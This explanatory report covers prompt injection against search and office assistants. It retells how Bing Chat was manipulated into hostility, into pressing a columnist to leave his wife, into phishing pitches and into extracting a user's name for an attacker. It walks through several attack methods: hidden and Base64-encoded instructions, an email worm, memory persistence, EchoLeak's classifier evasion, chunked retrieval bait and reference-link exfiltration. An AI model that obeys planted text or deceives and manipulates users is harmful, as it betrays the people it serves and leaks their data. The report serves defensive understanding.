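# Language models in search engines and office software: the security risks of mass deployment

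## How do search engines and office programs use language models, and why can outside text command them?

Since 2023 Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have put language models into search engines and office software. A language model is a program trained on text to continue whatever text it receives, including instructions. The companies build the model into an assistant, a product that can look up web pages, open emails and files, and in many cases send messages or change documents for its user. Microsoft 365 Copilot, Gemini in Gmail and ChatGPT's search function are examples.

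Strangers can write much of what these assistants read. Anyone can publish a web page or send an email, and the model may follow text in it as instructions. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text makes a model follow instructions that its maker or user did not intend. A successful attacker may falsify an answer, trigger an action the user didn't request, or obtain private data, which is known as exfiltration.

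### From Bing Chat to the office suite

Microsoft launched Bing Chat, a chatbot inside its search engine, on 7 February 2023, along with a sidebar in the Edge browser that could summarise the page the user had open. Microsoft 365 Copilot followed late that year as a $30-a-month add-on for Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and Teams, according to TechRadar's *Barely any Microsoft 365 users are actually paying for Copilot*. Google began selling an assistant for Gmail and Docs in August 2023 and renamed it Gemini the following February. In May 2024, Google started placing AI Overviews, generated summaries with links, above ordinary search results in the United States. OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT that October.

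Far more people encounter these models through search than through office software. Google's *I/O 2026* (2026) reported over 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and over 1 billion for AI Mode, the company's conversational search. The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* reported that by October 2026 Google was merging both with traditional Search into one experience. The assistant is therefore becoming the way people get search results rather than a separate option.

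Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that it had more than 30 million paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, double the 15 million that Foley (2026) recorded in January in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats*. The new total is still about one in fifteen of the 450 million commercial subscribers in Foley's report. It excludes consumer subscriptions and the many office workers who use the free Copilot Chat, so it understates how many people have some version of the product. It also counts licences, some of which may be unused, though Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) reports that daily Copilot users rose by nearly 50 per cent in one quarter. The nearest figure for Google's office software is Gmail's user count, which is over 3 billion according to Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026), but that includes people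 who never use Gemini in Gmail.

The products also do more than they did at launch. In April 2026 Microsoft was making Agent Mode the default in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, according to Tech Times' *Microsoft Copilot Adoption Surges as Enterprise AI Usage Reaches New Highs* (2026). Agent Mode carries out several steps in a row inside a document. In November the company opened a preview in which a Copilot agent has its own account, file storage and mailbox, and can send email from that mailbox, according to Observer's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Offers Companies $7,500 in Credits to Put Copilot* (2026).

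### The path of a request

Suppose someone asks a search assistant which dishwashers under €600 are the quietest. The assistant starts with instructions from its maker, hidden from the user, about how long the answer should be, how to cite sources and which topics to decline. It turns the question into search queries and collects passages from a handful of web pages, a step called retrieval. This is the first point where a stranger's text can enter, since anyone who can publish a page, post a review or write in a forum can produce a passage that retrieval picks up. The assistant then combines the maker's instructions, the question and the passages into one body of text, called the context, and passes it to the language model. The model generates an answer, and the browser displays it with its links and pictures.

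Sometimes the model produces a tool call instead of an answer. This is a request for the product to run a function, such as another search. The product runs the function, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. Any text by strangers in the result therefore reaches the model too. The Edge sidebar sent the open page to the model directly, without a search. Users can also paste in text from elsewhere.

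Several assistants may draw on the same supply of web content. Microsoft said in July that its Web IQ service provides such content to other companies' assistants, including ChatGPT. A planted page that gets into a shared supply could therefore reach users of more than one product.

An office assistant follows the same steps but searches a more private collection. When an employee asks before a meeting what a supplier wants, the assistant searches the employee's mailbox, calendar, chats and shared files. Outsiders cannot add to this collection as freely as they can publish on the web, but anyone can add to it by sending an email, and shared documents, calendar invitations and job applications provide other ways. A connector, which lets the assistant read or act in another service, brings in whatever strangers have written there. Retrieval can find the supplier's message even if the employee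 has not opened it. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, depended on this. The assistant's tools also differ, and may send an email, create a file, move a meeting or run code.

```
maker's instructions -------+
user's request -------------+
retrieved pages, emails * --+--> context --> model --> answer --> display **
tool results * -------------+                  |
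      ^                                        v
      +-------------------------------- tool call **

 *   a stranger's text can enter here
 **  data can leave here
```

Microsoft notes in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks* that an attacker can hide the planted text from the reader by using white letters on a white background or non-printing characters, and that a plain text file with no special formatting also works. Models that accept images, sound and video can be attacked through those too. An assistant's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an outsider can put something in or get something out, grows with every source it can read.

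### One stream of text

Outside text can command a language model because of how the product assembles the context. *M* stands for the maker's instructions, *U* for the user's request, *R* for the retrieved text and *X* for a passage that an attacker has slipped into *R*. The plus sign means only that one text follows another.

```
ordinary request:     context = M + U + R
with planted text:    context = M + U + R + X
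```

The second line differs from the first only in having a longer text. The attacker has changed no code, stolen no password and gained no permission. But the model only computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is, given the whole sequence so far, and *X* is part of that sequence just as *M* is. If *X* contains a sentence phrased as an order, the most likely continuation may be the one that carries out the order.

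Developers use special markers to show where the system's text ends and the user's begins, and they train the model to give some parts more weight than others. However, the markers are themselves tokens in the same stream, and the weighting is a learned tendency. No separate component prevents the model from treating a sentence in *R* as a command.

Outside text can trigger unwanted actions even without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up a simulated email program on Phi-3-medium, a small Microsoft model. The instructions allowed the model to send email when the user asked but forbade it to act on requests inside emails. The user asked for a summary. One of the emails, a friendly note about a team-building event, included a request to confirm receipt, and the model called the function that sends email.

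Ordinary security checks do not catch such a sentence. A web form can reject a date of birth that contains letters because dates have a predictable format, but a request in plain English is valid content for an email. Microsoft's guidance for developers, *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, says that traditional input validation is insufficient because the AI cannot distinguish the user's input from external content.

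### Injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Bing Chat to reveal Microsoft's hidden instructions by asking it to ignore them and repeat the text above. In indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls a cross-prompt injection attack (XPIA), the attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will read for someone else. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated this against Bing Chat within weeks of its launch. Indirect injection matters most for search engines and office software because the victim only has to use the assistant normally.

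Jailbreaking is different from prompt injection, although the press often uses the words interchangeably. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get a model to produce something its maker has trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. Simon Willison, a programmer, coined the term prompt injection to mean the mixing of trusted and untrusted text in one context. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) complains that developers who confuse the two problems think prompt injection is only about embarrassing chatbot replies, and so dismiss it as irrelevant to their work.

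Safety training teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, but "send a confirmation to this address" is not a harmful request. It is acceptable from the user but not from a stranger's email. As Zverev and colleagues point out, the problem is the source of the instruction, so a model trained to refuse dangerous content can still follow such instructions from outside text.

Retrieved text is meant to influence the answer, so a successful injection is not always a security flaw. Microsoft calls an injection a vulnerability only when it leaks data, causes an unintended action or otherwise affects the user's security.

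### Measuring the separation

Researchers had blamed injection on the missing boundary between instructions and data for some time before anyone measured it. Zverev and colleagues supplied a definition. They treat a model *g* as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. Take a task *s*, some data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short extra request. Run the model once with the probe among the data and once with the probe among the instructions, and compare the outputs:

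```
separation(g) = average over (s, d, x) of  D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )
```

*D* is any measure of the difference between two output distributions. If a model joins its two inputs into one string, both runs process the same string, so the outputs match and the score is zero. A model that never executes anything in its data input would give very different outputs in the two runs and score high.

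Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real model, because there are far too many possible outputs and commercial makers may not disclose the probabilities. The researchers therefore used probes, which are requests whose answers contain a give-away word. In one example, the model is told to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the passage also contains a request to say what a group of crows is called. If "murder" appears in the output, the model has answered the request. If it does not, the model has probably treated the request as part of the text to assess. The test set has 9,160 such combinations of task, passage and probe. One score, utility, is the share of probes the model answers when they are among the instructions. The practical score is the share of those answered probes whose give-away word does not appear when the probe is in the data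 instead.

The table gives both scores, in per cent, for six of the nine models and for the average of the seven openly available ones.

| Model | No special measures: separation / utility | Best prompt wording: separation / utility | Extra training: separation / utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 20.8 / 83.3 | 95.3 / 96.6 | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 56.6 / 79.2 | 89.5 / 83.2 | not tested |
| Gemma-2B | 73.2 / 36.7 | 92.4 / 15.3 | 95.0 / 30.1 |
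| Phi-3-mini | 13.3 / 84.8 | 30.8 / 86.2 | 97.0 / 69.2 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | 44.3 / 83.3 | 62.6 / 59.7 | 93.3 / 16.5 |
| Llama-3 (8B) | 30.8 / 86.0 | 49.8 / 74.0 | 98.4 / 51.6 |
| Average, seven open models | 37.5 / 67.8 | 52.6 / 62.3 | 95.5 / 50.0 |

Without special measures, GPT-4 answered the planted question in about four out of five cases where it could answer it. The more capable model in a family tended to be worse at separating instructions from data, with GPT-4 scoring below GPT-3.5 and Llama-3 below Llama-2. The researchers suspect that weaker models look better only because they struggle to do two things at once. Extra training raised separation above 93 per cent in every open model, but it reduced utility by more than a quarter on average, and Llama-2 lost most of its utility.

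Some of these figures probably overstate the problem. None of the models had a true data input, so the experiment used the user's message instead, which developers train models to obey. Careful wording then almost eliminated the problem in GPT-4. But GPT-4 had helped write the test set, which weakens that result, and it still executed hundreds of probes after being explicitly told not to. In other ways, the figures may understate the problem, because the probes were harmless questions that nobody had refined, while an attacker can try one wording after another.

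All nine models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are of limited use for judging the products of late 2026, but the tendency persists. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 recommended one of three options to simulated users. A seller who controlled only the text attached to its own offer put general directions for the assistant in that text. The simulated users then chose the seller's offer more often in all 18 combinations of test environment and user model, with average gains of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in the three environments. The users were themselves language models and the tasks were synthetic, so the figures are a poor guide to what real shoppers would do, but they are good evidence that outside text still redirects a much newer assistant.

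### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Mixing instructions with data caused security problems before language models. Many websites keep their records in databases that take commands in a language called SQL. A carelessly written site builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types into a form. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database runs it, and the visitor may be able to read or alter the whole database. Willison named prompt injection after this flaw, which is called SQL injection. Security staff who know SQL injection tend to expect the same fix to work for prompt injection.

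Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on the subject, warned against that expectation in December 2025. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the agency's technical director for platforms research, acknowledges that the two attacks look alike. He gives the example of an AI assistant that scores CVs for a recruiter, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the assistant to approve the application. The candidate's data becomes an instruction, as in the web form.

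SQL injection has a fix that does not carry over to language models. With a parameterised query, the program sends the database a command with a gap in it, and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the gap. Because the command is already fixed, the database treats that text as a value, even if it is valid SQL. This works because a database engine handles commands and values as different kinds of thing. A language model does not make that distinction, because inside it, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'".

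A gap of this kind is hard to build for language models. A database can store a name without interpreting it, but an assistant has to interpret an email to summarise it, and a request in the email is part of its meaning. An assistant that didn't interpret the text it retrieved would be of no use to the recruiter.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be", which is a judgement about current models, not a proof about all possible ones. Zverev and colleagues hope that new architectures could keep the two kinds of input apart, and their results show that extra training can make a model behave nearly all the time as if a boundary existed. But a separation score of 95 per cent still leaves some failures, and an attacker who can send a thousand emails may need only one to succeed. A parameterised query, by contrast, rules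 out SQL injection whatever the visitor types. Present evidence supports the agency's view, because no published method gives a general-purpose model the guarantee that databases have had for decades.

SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, after most websites had come to use databases but before most had protected them. Safe habits became the default only after a decade of breaches. David C fears that companies are repeating the pattern by embedding language models in most of their applications, and this time developers who want to build securely have no equivalent default to adopt.

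### The confused deputy

The British agency recommends an older idea, the confused deputy, as the better guide. A confused deputy is a program with wide rights that somebody with few rights tricks into using those rights on their behalf. For example, a print service might run with an administrator's access and print any file whose name it receives. A junior employee who cannot open the payroll file could then get a copy by asking the service to print it. This is fairly simple to fix by having the service check the rights of the person who asked before it opens the file.

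An office assistant makes that check difficult. Microsoft explains that the assistant typically works with its user's permissions because it could not otherwise find the user's files. When a stranger's email leads the model to call a tool, the product treats the call as coming from the user's assistant and confirms that the user has the necessary rights. It cannot tell that the stranger prompted the call, because it lost that information when it joined the texts into one context. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what a confused one can do. In the agency's view, if an organisation cannot accept the remaining risk, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

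*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and traced every surveyed attack on the tools of AI agents to one cause, "principal trust inversion", in which the agent gives outside content the trust it should give the person it serves. One researcher sorted the papers and no second reader checked the sorting, so the claim that every attack has this cause deserves some caution. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the company's approach in similar terms on the October 2026 earnings call. According to Microsoft's transcript, he spoke of separating "intelligence from authority", with identity and permissions enforced outside the model.

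### What a data theft needs

Willison identified three conditions that must all hold for an attacker to steal data by planting instructions in what an assistant reads, and named them the lethal trifecta. The assistant must read untrusted content, have access to private data, and have some means of communication that the attacker can observe.

The way data gets out is the least obvious of these, because the assistant need not appear to send anything. Its answer can include a picture that the browser fetches from a web address. If planted text gets the model to write private data into that address, the browser sends the data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the picture, without the user clicking anything. A link can carry data the same way but requires a click. Microsoft also lists tools that write to public places. It describes a subtler channel too, in which an attacker who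 can see whether the assistant has called a tool learns one bit of information from each call or its absence.

A search assistant with no information about its user has little for an attacker to steal, even if it reads many hostile pages. Access to the user's chat history or mailbox meets the second condition, private data. An office assistant meets the first two conditions by design, because it reads private files and a mailbox that outsiders can write to. The remaining condition is a route for sending the data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products that had leaks of this type between April 2023 and June 2025, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Google Bard, Slack and ChatGPT. He reports that the makers fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, mostly by closing that route.

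The three conditions apply only to theft. An attacker who wants to falsify an answer only needs to get text to the model, and one who wants to cause an unwanted action also needs the model to have a suitable tool. A user can bring all three conditions together by connecting a mailbox, a file store and a web tool from three different suppliers, and Willison sees nothing that the suppliers can then do to protect that user.

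## What did the first attacks on Bing Chat show?

The study that introduced indirect prompt injection began in Saarbrücken, Germany, in mid-February 2023, about a week after Microsoft launched Bing Chat. Kai Greshake and Christoph Endres of the IT company sequire technology took the idea to researchers at CISPA, a centre for information security. In *Security vulnerabilities in AI chatbots uncovered*, Koltermann (2023) recounts that the group ran its first experiments and wrote them up within a week.

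Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues posted *More than you've asked for* on 23 February 2023. The paper showed that planted text could redirect an assistant, but mainly on a mock application, because they could not yet use Bing Chat. They gained access soon afterwards, and a longer version in May added tests on Bing Chat itself.

### The two test beds

The mock application was a chat program that could search the web, read the page open in a browser, fetch pages by web address, read and send email, look up contacts and keep notes between conversations. The researchers wrote everything these functions returned, so the program never sent real email or searched the internet. They first ran it on text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and later on GPT-4. Their hidden instructions for the GPT-4 version included one to avoid prompt injections, but the attacks still worked.

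GPT-4 was easier to attack than the models before it. In February, Greshake and colleagues found that the older models often ignored a planted instruction to draw out the user's name, and that text-davinci-003 had trouble following an attacker's instructions across several exchanges. Both attacks worked on GPT-4. The researchers had expected this, because a model that follows instructions better will also follow an attacker's instructions better. The planted texts differed between the two sets of tests, so the comparison was not controlled, but the result fits what Zverev and colleagues later measured within families of models.

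Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, with filters that Microsoft did not fully describe. The researchers used it through the Edge sidebar, which could read the open page if the user allowed it. They hid instructions in HTML comments, parts of a page's code that the browser does not display. They opened the pages from their own computers so that nobody else's assistant could read the instructions.

```
hidden text in open page --> sidebar --> context --> model --> questions to user

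|
attacker's server <-- user clicks <-- link containing name <-- user gives name
```

Greshake explained in Vice's *Hackers Can Turn Bing’s AI Chatbot Into a Convincing Scammer, Researchers Say* that Bing Chat read some of the current tab's content when a sidebar conversation began, so the user did not have to ask about the page for planted text to reach the chatbot. The text then stayed active until the user cleared the conversation and closed the page.

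### What Bing Chat did

In one test, the planted text gave Bing Chat the goal of learning the user's real name and putting it into a link. A researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the researcher claimed to be a journalist, it asked what topics they wrote about and whether they used their real name. Once it had a name, it offered a link to an exclusive website, with an access code supposedly generated from that name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. The researchers had in mind governments that want to identify journalists or whistleblowers and could plant such text where these people are likely to read it.

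The false gift card was an ordinary phishing scam, in which a criminal tricks someone into handing over a password. The planted instructions were for Bing Chat to convince the user that they had won a $200 Amazon voucher and had to log in through a given link to claim it. Bing Chat wrote the sales pitch, including a warning that the offer would soon expire. The instructions on another page were to include a malicious link in ordinary answers. Bing Chat listed the link after two genuine search results, where a reader could easily mistake it for another source.

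Other pages made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly or deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. To slant its answers politically, the researchers planted a short biography of a conservative or liberal user and told Bing Chat to agree with that user. The researchers named no political topics, but the answers often matched the views described across a range of topics.

They also told Bing Chat not to use *The New York Times*. It left the newspaper out of a summary of the day's headlines, although the newspaper still appeared among the links. When asked about the omission, it said the newspaper had lost its credibility and searched for support. In one session it cited an article reporting that Twitter had removed the newspaper's verification badge, which is not evidence of poor journalism. The article was real, so a user would have had to read it to notice that it didn't support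 the claim.

Attackers could also make the assistant useless. One page contained instructions to carry out a long background task before each reply, and Bing Chat often timed out. Instructions on another page made it replace the letters in its search queries with lookalike characters, so the search returned irrelevant pages. Bing Chat sometimes still answered the original question and cited those pages as its sources.

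### What only the mock applications showed

The researchers demonstrated three further attacks without using a real product. One, an email worm, started when a user asked the assistant to check for new mail and one message contained instructions for the assistant. The model looked up the user's contacts and sent each of them a copy of the message. Each copy would affect any recipient whose assistant also read and sent email. The worm was not stealthy, because the model's final reply to the user reported that it had followed the instructions and emailed everyone.

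Researchers also tested persistence, which is an attack's ability to outlast the conversation it began in. They let the model save notes, and planted text made it store an instruction to talk like a pirate. After a reset, the model behaved normally until the user asked about the previous conversation. It then read the note and resumed the accent. The accent was a harmless substitute for whatever an attacker might want the model to do.

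In the remote-control test, the planted text instructed the model to fetch "updates" from a server before handling each request. Whoever ran the server could change the assistant's instructions at any time without planting anything new. The model fetched the pirate instruction from the server and followed it when summarising a web page about birds.

### The unguarded entrance and the bare goal

Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak into the chat window, but it followed the same sort of instructions when they were in a web page it retrieved. Its filters evidently checked the user's request and the model's answer but not the retrieved text. The check on answers was also weak. Bing Chat deleted an answer partway through if it clearly broke the rules, but it kept playing the role the injected text had given it when answering later questions.

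Extending the input filter to web pages would not have been enough. The researchers also encoded one of their planted texts in Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters and digits, and told Bing Chat to decode it. The attack still worked. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would find none in the encoded text. Crude ways of hiding instructions also kept working for years. Schneier's *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* describes a later demonstration against ChatGPT in which a document shared through Google Drive contained instructions in white, size-one text.

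The other lasting finding was that an attacker had to write very little. The planted text stated a goal but seldom explained how to persuade the user. When the researchers asked only that Bing Chat get the user to follow a link, it described the link as an urgent security update for the Edge browser. Swindlers have long relied on urgency and false claims of authority, and the model had presumably learned both from its training text. The planted texts often worked on the first attempt, and the researchers left the spelling mistakes in to show how little polish they needed.

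This makes scams easier to run and harder to spot in advance. A conventional phishing email contains its pitch, so a mail filter can look for the wording. Here the model writes the pitch during the conversation and fits it to what the user has just said. The researchers did not test whether people would fall for it, and they admitted some attempts were blatant.

### Six predicted threats

The paper classifies attacks by how the text arrives, whom it targets and what it achieves. An attacker can put the text on a page for the system to retrieve, send it by email, or trick the user into pasting it. The text can be very short. In the mock application, 34 tokens (1.8 per cent of the context) hidden in a version of Wikipedia's Einstein article made the model search for a keyword that led to a longer set of instructions.

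The six threats are information gathering, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of availability. Later cases in real products bear out much of the list:

- **Information gathering.** EchoLeak took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Willison (2026) describes a test in which a website got Anthropic's assistant Claude to give away a user's name, home city and employer.
- **Fraud.** Hurley (2025) reports that the security company Cato Networks fooled AI browsers with instructions placed after the # sign in an otherwise legitimate web address. Microsoft and Perplexity reportedly fixed the flaw.
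- **Malware.** Bing Chat itself had already served malicious links in the 2023 tests. The worm ran only on the mock application, though researchers have since built others.
- **Intrusion.** Persistence has moved beyond research. Microsoft (2026) found real websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that, when clicked, sent the user's assistant instructions to alter its memory. Remote control has a partial parallel in the Claude test, where the attacker's site directed the assistant from page to page within one task.
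- **Manipulated content.** The same buttons are an example, since Microsoft classes them as an attempt to poison an assistant's recommendations.
- **Availability.** The tests on Bing Chat remain the clearest case, as they disabled a product that people were using.

Apart from the buttons, these are researchers' demonstrations. They confirm that the predicted attacks are possible in real products, but provide little evidence of how often criminals use such attacks.

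### No success rates

The paper reports on selected sessions and doesn't say how many attempts failed. The researchers explained that a success rate is hard to define for a conversation, because success depends on what the user asks first, whether the planted text takes effect, and whether the deception holds up under later questions. That is a fair reason to leave the figure out of a first study, but without it nobody can use the results to estimate risk.

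The researchers also planted text in code that GitHub Copilot, a tool for completing programs, would read. The text changed Copilot's suggestions in small examples but lost much of its effect inside larger programs. The attacks on Bing Chat may also have depended on the surrounding text. The sidebar tests did not require getting a page into the search results, which a real attacker may have to do.

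The team tested a narrow range of products. It had no access to Microsoft 365 Copilot or ChatGPT's plugins, so it based its predictions about office software on the mock application. Microsoft and OpenAI have since replaced the models many times, but a handful of sessions is still enough to establish that a widely available product followed a stranger's instructions while its maker's filters were running.

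### Hostile answers without an attacker

Bing Chat had alarmed users before researchers attacked it, and in most of those cases nobody had planted instructions for it to follow. In *Is Bing too belligerent?*, O'Brien describes a long conversation in which it denied its past mistakes, compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. In *Unnerving interactions with ChatGPT and the new Bing*, Mollman (2023) describes a two-hour session in which it told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

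In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week of testing, Microsoft blamed Bing Chat's bad replies on sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model about what it was answering. Microsoft added that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Session length cannot be the whole explanation, because the AP got defensive replies after only a handful of questions about Bing Chat's errors.

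Some of the hostility did involve outside text. Willison (2023), in *Bing*, reproduces an exchange with Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published Bing Chat's hidden rules. When von Hagen asked what it knew about him, Bing Chat searched for his name, found his posts about the rules and called him a potential threat. Greshake and colleagues cite a similar case, in which Bing Chat turned hostile after reading a user's critical post, and interpret it as an accidental indirect injection. This interpretation uses the term loosely, since neither account mentions any instruction to be hostile in the text Bing Chat read. Still, the cases show that retrieved text could change how the assistant treated its user even when the writer did not intend this.

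On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. According to its follow-up post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns. Microsoft soon began to relax the limits, and Windows Central reported one of several increases in *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*.

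A cap on conversation length suits a model that drifts over a long conversation, but it does little against planted text, which enters the context at the start. Microsoft's first response to the sidebar attack was also narrow. The company told Vice that the technique worked only in the preview version of Edge, and it stopped Bing Chat from reading pages hosted at github.io, where the researchers had put their demonstration. Greshake's article *The Dark Side of LLMs* pointed out that the attack still worked from a copy of the page saved on the user's own computer. The article called language models unsafe until someone could mitigate injection. In August Koltermann reported that the companies had not yet been able to fully fix the vulnerabilities.

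Microsoft closed one route for stolen data that summer. Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*, a post on a security blog, describes a page whose planted text took effect after two turns, well within even the original cap. The text made Bing Chat put a summary of the page and the conversation, including any passwords on the page, into an image address, and loading the image leaked the data without a click. The blogger reported the flaw on 8 April 2023, and Microsoft told him of a fix on 15 June. As far as he could tell, the fix relied partly on a content security policy, a web page's list of the sites from which the browser may load images and other content. The new list allowed images only from a few of Microsoft's own addresses, so the browser would not contact the attacker's server even if planted text still controlled the model.

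## How could an email take data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click?

Microsoft 365 Copilot, like Bing Chat, had a content security policy that let the browser load images only from sites on an approved list. Copilot also had a filter for planted instructions and another for links to outside sites. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, found that one email could get past all three protections and send an employee's private data to an attacker.

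*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is an account by the finders of the flaw, which they named EchoLeak. In a zero-click attack, the victim does not have to open, click or approve anything, though the assistant must still be in ordinary use.

Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately and kept it secret until 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, said Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May (Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Gruss thought five months was very slow and attributed the delay partly to the time it took to find the right Microsoft teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

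The flaw's public identifier is CVE-2025-32711. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists two scores on CVSS, a severity scale from 0 to 10. Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical) and the US standards agency NIST gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores assume that the attacker needs no account and no action by the victim. Microsoft scored it higher because it also counted effects beyond the flawed component and a limited ability for the attacker to alter data.

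Suppose an employee asks Copilot how to apply for parental leave. A few days earlier, a stranger sent her a long email that resembles a staff handbook, and she has not opened it.

```
attacker's email --> mailbox --> retrieval --> context --> model --> answer
                                     ^                                 |
                                     |                                 v
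                           employee's question               browser loads image

|

v
                            attacker's server <-- Teams link-preview service
```

### An email addressed to its reader

Microsoft's first safeguard was a classifier, a program trained to recognise planted instructions and keep them from the model. The researchers got past it by writing the instructions as if for the person receiving the email, without mentioning Copilot, assistants or AI. Office email often contains requests to look something up or pass it on, so blocking them all would block much of the company's ordinary email.

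Ravia blames a shortage of good training examples, since an injection can take almost any subject, tone or language. In Ravia's account, the wording disguised the instructions, although Goldman's article describes them as hidden. A person could have read the whole email and seen only rather odd office instructions.

### How the email got into the answer

The email had no effect until Copilot retrieved it. Goldman says Copilot scans email in the background, which suggests that arrival alone could set off the attack. Ravia instead says Copilot retrieves email in response to a user's question. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* adds that Aim's demonstration video shows the victim asking about a subject in the attacker's email. The attacker therefore had to predict what employees would ask.

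Many retrieval systems compare texts by their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what each text is about. An embedding can be pictured as an arrow, and texts on similar subjects have arrows pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows align:

```
similarity(a, b) = (a1*b1 + a2*b2 + ...) / (length of a * length of b)
```

The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a made-up example with only two numbers, the first stands for staff matters and the second for money. The question about leave is (4, 1), a guide to leave is (3, 1) and an invoice is (1, 4). The question's similarity is 0.997 to the guide and 0.47 to the invoice, so the system retrieves the guide first. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and the system typically keeps a fixed number of the best matches.

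An email about one subject has one arrow and matches few questions. An attacker can send many emails on different subjects, or one long email that the retrieval system cuts into chunks, each with its own embedding. The researchers chose the long email. Each part began by announcing a complete guide to some subject, such as employee onboarding, common HR questions or leave of absence, and then repeated the same instructions. The email's chance of retrieval depended on its best chunk:

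```
score(email) = highest of similarity(question, chunk 1),
                          similarity(question, chunk 2), ...
```

Adding a chunk on another subject cannot lower that score, and the new chunk may match another question. Every chunk contained the instructions, so Copilot received them whichever chunk it retrieved.

The researchers had also considered sending many copies of one text with some characters replaced or added, which would be less conspicuous. A language model can still read an altered copy, but the copy's embedding may be quite different from the original's. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 model, the similarity between a text and its altered copy fell as low as 0.7, which was lower than the similarity between "Greeting card messages" and "Exploring philosophy of science".

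On ada-002's scale, a score of 0.7 means that the altered copy looked almost unrelated to its original. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68* got 0.70 from the same model for a sentence about recession and another about tulips. The scale varies between models. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) found that pairs of sentences scoring about 0.8 had an average human similarity rating of 0.763 (out of 1) with one model and 0.189 with another. Aim did not use this method, because it did not know which embedding model Copilot used and so could not choose copies that spread out well. It also did not know for certain that Copilot compared embeddings at all.

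Later experiments confirm that getting planted text retrieved is an obstacle for attackers. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 public collections of between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, adding one planted text for each test question and checking whether it appeared in the top five results. The planted text never did unless it had an opening that matched the question. When it began with about ten tokens chosen by computer to match the question, it nearly always appeared in the top five in most of the collections. Copying the question into the text was less reliable, and on one collection worked only about a fifth of the time.

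The size of the collection made no clear difference, but planted text failed more often when many genuine documents closely matched the question. If the employee's company had several good documents on parental leave, the attacker's chunk would have had to outrank them. It would have ranked high more easily for a question that the company's files barely covered. Chang and colleagues knew each question in advance and could query the embedding model, which Aim could not do with Copilot. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the long email for various topics but gives no success rate.

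### From a secret to a web address

The context now held the employee's question, the attacker's chunk and whatever else Copilot had found, perhaps including the real leave policy and a letter about her salary. The chunk contained an instruction to add the most sensitive item in the context to the end of a web address on the attacker's server. The attacker did not need to know what secrets the company had, because the model selected the item.

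The address then had to get into the answer. Copilot writes answers in Markdown, a simple notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and pictures. Microsoft's filter removed links to outside sites before the user saw them, but only links in the usual form, where the address comes directly after the link's text. The filter missed Markdown's other common form, the reference link, where the text has a label and the address appears next to that label elsewhere in the answer.

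A link alone would have required the employee to click, as an earlier flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot did. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and put what it found into a link as invisible characters. Clicking the link sent the data to the attacker. Microsoft learned of that flaw in February 2024 and fixed it in July.

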